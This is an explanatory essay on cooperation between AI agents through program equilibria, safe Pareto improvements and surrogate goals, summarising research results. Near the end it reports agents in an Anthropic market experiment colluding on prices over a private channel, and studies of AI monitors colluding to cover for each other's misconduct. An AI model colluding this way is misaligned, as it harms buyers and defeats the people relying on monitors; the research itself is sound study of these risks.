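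Programs that cooperate only when the other program's code is identical to their own are too fragile for practical use. *Parametric Bounded Löb's Theorem and Robust Cooperation of Bounded Agents* (2016) points out that two such programs will defect against each other if one is written in C++ and the other in Python. Conitzer and Oesterheld imagine two charitable funds, each of which would like to move its money from local causes to a shared one if the other did too. Each fund's software contains code for its own local causes, so the two programs would never match.

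A sturdier program looks for a proof that the other will cooperate, and defects if it can't find one. Two such programs can cooperate with each other, even though each must first prove that the other will. According to Löb's theorem, a result in logic from 1955, a system that can prove "if this statement is provable, it is true" can also prove the statement. Here the statement is that both programs cooperate. If it were provable, each program would find the proof and cooperate, so the statement would be true. The programs' proof system can prove this conditional claim without first establishing that a proof of cooperation exists. A proof of mutual cooperation therefore exists, and both programs find it if they can search through long enough proofs.

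Small changes to a program that cooperates only if it can prove the other program will cooperate can leave it worse off. A similar-sounding program cooperates unless it can prove that the other will defect. *Formalization, Transparency, and Collusion in Open-Source Game Theory* (Duclaux, Formenti and colleagues, 2026) gives a computer-checked proof that when these two programs meet, the second cooperates and the first defects.

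A program can also reach agreement by simulating the other player's program and copying its move. To end the chain of simulations, it has a small chance of cooperating unconditionally, as in DiGiovanni and Clifton's approach. If that chance is 1%, a player who always defects against the program earns 1.02 points on average, instead of the 2 it would earn by cooperating. But with three players, each program has to simulate two others, each of which simulates two more, so the simulations can multiply faster than the 1% chance stops them. *Characterising Simulation-Based Program Equilibria* (2024) identifies this as a limit of the method.

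Separately developed agents would be unlikely to use the same method. In *A Note on the Compatibility of Different Robust Program Equilibria*, Oesterheld (2022) proves that a program that simulates and a program that searches for proofs can still cooperate with each other in the Prisoner's Dilemma. Games with several good outcomes are again harder. Tennenholtz proved that program equilibria can support nearly every way of dividing a surplus, as DiGiovanni and Clifton's disclosure programs can, so two agents can't determine which division to choose just by reading each other's code.

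### Can language models use this?

A language model's behaviour comes from billions of numerical weights, which another agent can't read the way it would read a short program. But a principal could have a model write a program and then commit to what the program does. In *Evaluating LLMs in Open-Source Games*, Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner (2025) tested whether models can read and write such programs.

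In the reading test, models read the code of 239 strategies for the repeated Prisoner's Dilemma and predicted whether each would cooperate for ten rounds with a partner that always cooperates. The best model, OpenAI's o4-mini, was right 88% of the time when the researchers hid the strategies' names and 84% when they replaced every name in the code with a meaningless string. Newer models would probably do better, but a 12% error rate is high if a single misreading lets the other side take everything.

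In one test, copies of Kimi K2 wrote programs to play each other and revised them after seeing the other's previous version. Some were told to cooperate without deceiving, some to deceive when that was to their advantage, and some only to maximise their score. The deceivers did not clearly outscore their opponents. In a model of long-run competition, both cooperators and deceivers could persist in the repeated Prisoner's Dilemma, but the score-maximisers displaced both in the more complicated Coin Game.

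The programs read their opponents' code most in the first round and then relied mainly on how their opponents had played. The experiment is therefore better evidence about repeated play than about cooperation through reading code.

### Making failure cheaper without changing who wins

None of these mechanisms settles which agreement to choose, so agents may still disagree. *Safe Pareto improvements for delegated game playing* (Oesterheld and Conitzer, 2022) shows how principals can reduce the damage from such disagreement. A safe Pareto improvement is a change to the agents' instructions that leaves no principal worse off, and at least one better off in some cases, however the agents would have played.

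In another version of the ten-unit game, if both agents commit to demanding 8, their companies sue each other and each ends up 5 units worse off than if they had never met.

| | Second agent stays flexible | Second agent commits to 8 |
|---|---|---|
| First agent stays flexible | 5, 5 | 2, 8 |
| First agent commits to 8 | 8, 2 | −5, −5 |

In the equilibrium where both agents choose at random, each now commits 30% of the time. They end up in court in 9% of cases, and each company gains 4.1 on average.

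If the companies agreed never to sue, they would be worse off because the agents would take more risks. A clash of commitments would then leave each company with 0, as in the original game, where each agent commits 60% of the time and gains only 3.2 on average.

A better plan is to rule out lawsuits and instruct both agents to keep treating a clash as a loss of 5. Their payoffs look the same as before, so they have no reason to play differently. They still clash 9% of the time, but the companies now lose nothing when they do, and each company gains 4.55 on average. An agent that would have committed and won 8 while the other gave way still wins 8. The companies don't have to predict which agent would win or agree on which one should win.

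In the game of Chicken, two drivers head towards each other, and each chooses whether to swerve or dare the other by driving straight. *Choosing What Game to Play without Selecting Equilibria* (2025) considers someone who can either let Alice and Bob play Chicken or give them $5 each. Whether the $5 is better for them than playing depends on how they would have played. If each expects to win because the other will swerve, neither may want this compromise.

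### What has to hold

The plan assumes that agents play two games the same way if the payoffs have the same structure, and that they never choose a move when another would be better whatever the other side does. Both assumptions are reasonable for ideal players but less reliable for language models, whose play in the concert game changed with the language of the instructions. A model told to pretend that a harmless outcome costs 5 units may not avoid it as strongly as it would avoid a lawsuit.

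Each company must also be able to check the other's instructions to its agent. A company could secretly tell its agent that a clash costs nothing and have it commit every time. Against an agent that commits 30% of the time, the company would then average 5.6 instead of 4.55. If both companies did this, their agents would always clash. *Promises Made, Promises Kept* (2025) studies safe Pareto improvements built on commitments that others can verify afterwards.

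Sauerberg and Oesterheld (2026), in *Expanding and Evaluating the Applicability of Safe Pareto Improvements*, show that sometimes the players don't need altered goals. In their version of Chicken, the second player can also concede, which gives the first player 8 and the second 0. The second player would never choose to concede, because swerving is always better for them. But 8 is the largest total available, and the players can share it if they can make payments to each other.

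They therefore agree to write "dare" or "swerve" on paper instead of playing directly, and settle in advance the outcome for each pair of answers. If the first player writes "dare" and the second writes "swerve", the second concedes and receives 3 from the first.

| Choices | Original payoffs | New payoffs |
|---|---|---|
| First dares, second swerves | 5, 1 | 5, 3 |
| First swerves, second dares | 1, 5 | 3, 5 |
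| Both swerve | 3, 3 | 4, 4 |
| Both dare | −9, −9 | −2, −2 |

Every new payoff is half the old one plus 2.5, so the players face the same balance of risks and should play as before. If both write "dare", a random draw makes them crash with probability 5/12 and swerve otherwise. They have to keep some risk of a crash, because without it both would have more reason to dare.

This method would not work for the ten-unit game. Every agreement already shares out all ten units, so the players could improve only the outcome when they clash, and that would change their incentives. Sauerberg and Oesterheld avoid such obstacles by having the players sell an outside party a contract whose value depends on the game's result. Under mild assumptions, these contracts make improvements possible in essentially every game except games of pure conflict. In tests on randomly generated games, their additions,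 especially payments between players, made safe improvements much more common than earlier methods did.

Another approach changes the outcome only when bargaining would otherwise fail. In *Safe Pareto Improvements for Expected Utility Maximizers in Program Games* (2024), programs first compute the outcome their default strategies would produce. If that outcome is a breakdown and both programs have the right instructions, they replace it with one that is better for both.

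### Surrogate goals

Threats are a special case. Suppose Alice tells Bob's agent that she will spend $100 on advertisements attacking Bob's business unless he leaves the local market. If the agent refuses and she carries out the threat, she has wasted $100 and Bob has lost customers.

Bob can give his agent a surrogate goal, an extra goal meant to draw threats away from what he cares about. For example, the agent might care as much about preventing Alice from burning $100 of her own money as about preventing the advertisements. Alice can then threaten to burn the money instead. She has the same chance of getting her way, but if the agent refuses, Bob's business is unharmed. Alice has no reason to object to this, whereas she would lose if the agent refused all threats. But she has to believe that the agent cares about the burned money, and she has no reason to switch threats unless the agent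 gives in slightly less often to the old kind.

Oesterheld, Riché and colleagues (2026), in *Implementing surrogate goals for safer bargaining in LLM-based agents*, ran what they believe is the first experiment on this idea. They wrote 101 scenarios, each with an ordinary threat and an equally expensive threat to burn money, and measured whether a model gave in equally often to both. Simply explaining the surrogate goal in the instructions worked poorly. Training the model on examples worked much better, as did splitting the job into three separate requests, in which the model first checked for a surrogate threat, then translated it into the ordinary threat it stood for, and finally answered the translation without seeing the original.

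The three-step method also had the fewest side effects. An agent with this surrogate goal shouldn't, for example, start campaigning against an artist who burns banknotes. In situations where money might burn but nobody was making a threat, the method changed the models' choices by roughly 1% to 5%, compared with about 9% for the trained models.

These results show that a model can imitate the required behaviour, but not that the behaviour would protect anyone. No agent played Alice, so nobody knows whether real threateners would notice the surrogate goal, believe in it and change their threats. The models, which included GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and Claude 3, are also old. A surrogate goal is of little use to an agent that gives in to every threat, and in early trials some models gave in to pointless threats as often as to real ones, so the researchers had to instruct them not to.

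### Agreeing before the systems exist

Principals can arrange a safe Pareto improvement only if their agents can act on it. Torges proposes that developers start earlier by agreeing to build systems that bargain in compatible ways. They could coordinate on the rewards their systems receive and the partners they face in training, or on a shared bargaining module.

Once two developers have chosen the same rule for compatibility, neither gains by secretly abandoning it, since a mismatch hurts both. They therefore need less monitoring than parties to an arms treaty or players who promise to cooperate in the Prisoner's Dilemma, where each can gain by breaking the promise.

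But the developers have to choose the rule first, and each rule favours someone. In the previous section's example, the favoured developer gained 60 and the other gained 20. If they release new systems repeatedly, a developer that refuses the unfavourable rule loses 20 in the first round but gains an extra 40 in every later round if its rival gives way. If both developers refuse for this reason, their systems clash until one gives way. Building one joint system would raise the same problem, because the developers would have to agree on how to divide the shares in it.

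The favoured developer could help secure an agreement by paying the other 20, leaving each with 40. Today's developers have courts to enforce such a contract, but future AI systems may not.

A safe Pareto improvement might be an easier first agreement because it doesn't change who wins, but the players can still disagree about how to divide the gains. In the Chicken example, another safe Pareto improvement would give the players 6 and 2 when the first dares and the second swerves, instead of the 5 and 3 in the table. It improves every result for the first player and leaves the second at least as well off as in the original game, but the second would prefer the version in the table. The players have less to lose in this dispute because they can always go back to the original game.

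Developers might also arrive at compatible rules without planning to. Torges suggests that they could release early systems, see them interact badly and adjust them until the systems work together, or that they could all adopt the same third-party bargaining module because it performs well. Trial and error depends on early failures being small enough for developers to learn from.

### When outsiders pay

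All these methods count only the gains of the parties involved, so they can miss effects on others, as Anthropic's pricing experiment shows. In it, agents coordinated their prices with and without a private channel. Every seller paid a wholesale price of 10 and had instructions to maximise its own profit. In Joseph Bertrand's standard theory of such a market, buyers go to the cheapest seller, so sellers undercut each other until the price is close to 10.

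In the first round, one agent wrote over the private channel that "a price war just burns everyone's margin" and offered to coordinate who would serve which customers.

Without the private channel, the agents only matched prices through the public listings. This is weaker evidence of collusion than an explicit agreement, because sellers with equal costs also end up at the same price when they compete hard. The important figure is how far above 10 the price stays, which Anthropic doesn't report.

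Still, public prices alone could support a cartel. Suppose two sellers, whose goods cost them 10 each, face 100 buyers who would each pay up to 20. At a price of 20, the sellers share the market and earn 500 each per round. A seller that cuts its price to 19 earns 900 once, and then nothing if the other responds with a price war. If there is always an 80% chance of another round, each seller can expect to earn 2,500 in total while both stay at 20. The same reasoning supports cooperation in the repeated Prisoner's Dilemma, but here the sellers create no surplus, and their combined 1,000 a round comes entirely from the buyers.

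A safe Pareto improvement can have the same defect. A price war is the costly breakdown for the sellers, so any arrangement that makes it milder benefits them both, but buyers would prefer the full price war.

Duclaux and colleagues study settings where people rely on AI systems to check one another, for instance by reporting each other's misconduct. They model two agents as players in a Prisoner's Dilemma where both gain by keeping quiet, so mutual cooperation means collusion against the people in charge. They vary how much each agent's program learns about the other's code. With more information, the agents could sustain more collusion, and simulated populations became more collusive, apart from a few narrow exceptions when they had very little information. If an agent can always swap in a program that behaves differently but looks the same to the other agent, reading code adds no equilibria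 to those of the ordinary game.

A designer may want to limit what agents can verify about one another, because verification could help two monitors cover for each other. But it could also have prevented the patent lawsuit, since the companies went to court because one side couldn't verify the other's case. Designers therefore have to decide case by case who should be able to see what.

Tewolde suggests publishing a "mechanism card" for each cooperation mechanism, listing its guarantees, test results and known failures, similar to the documents AI companies publish about their models. The tests would have to measure effects on people outside the agreement as well as the agents' scores. Whether a mechanism can support useful cooperation without also supporting collusion is still an open question. In Anthropic's market, hiding the public listings might have stopped the agents from matching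 prices, but it would also have stopped buyers from comparing them.
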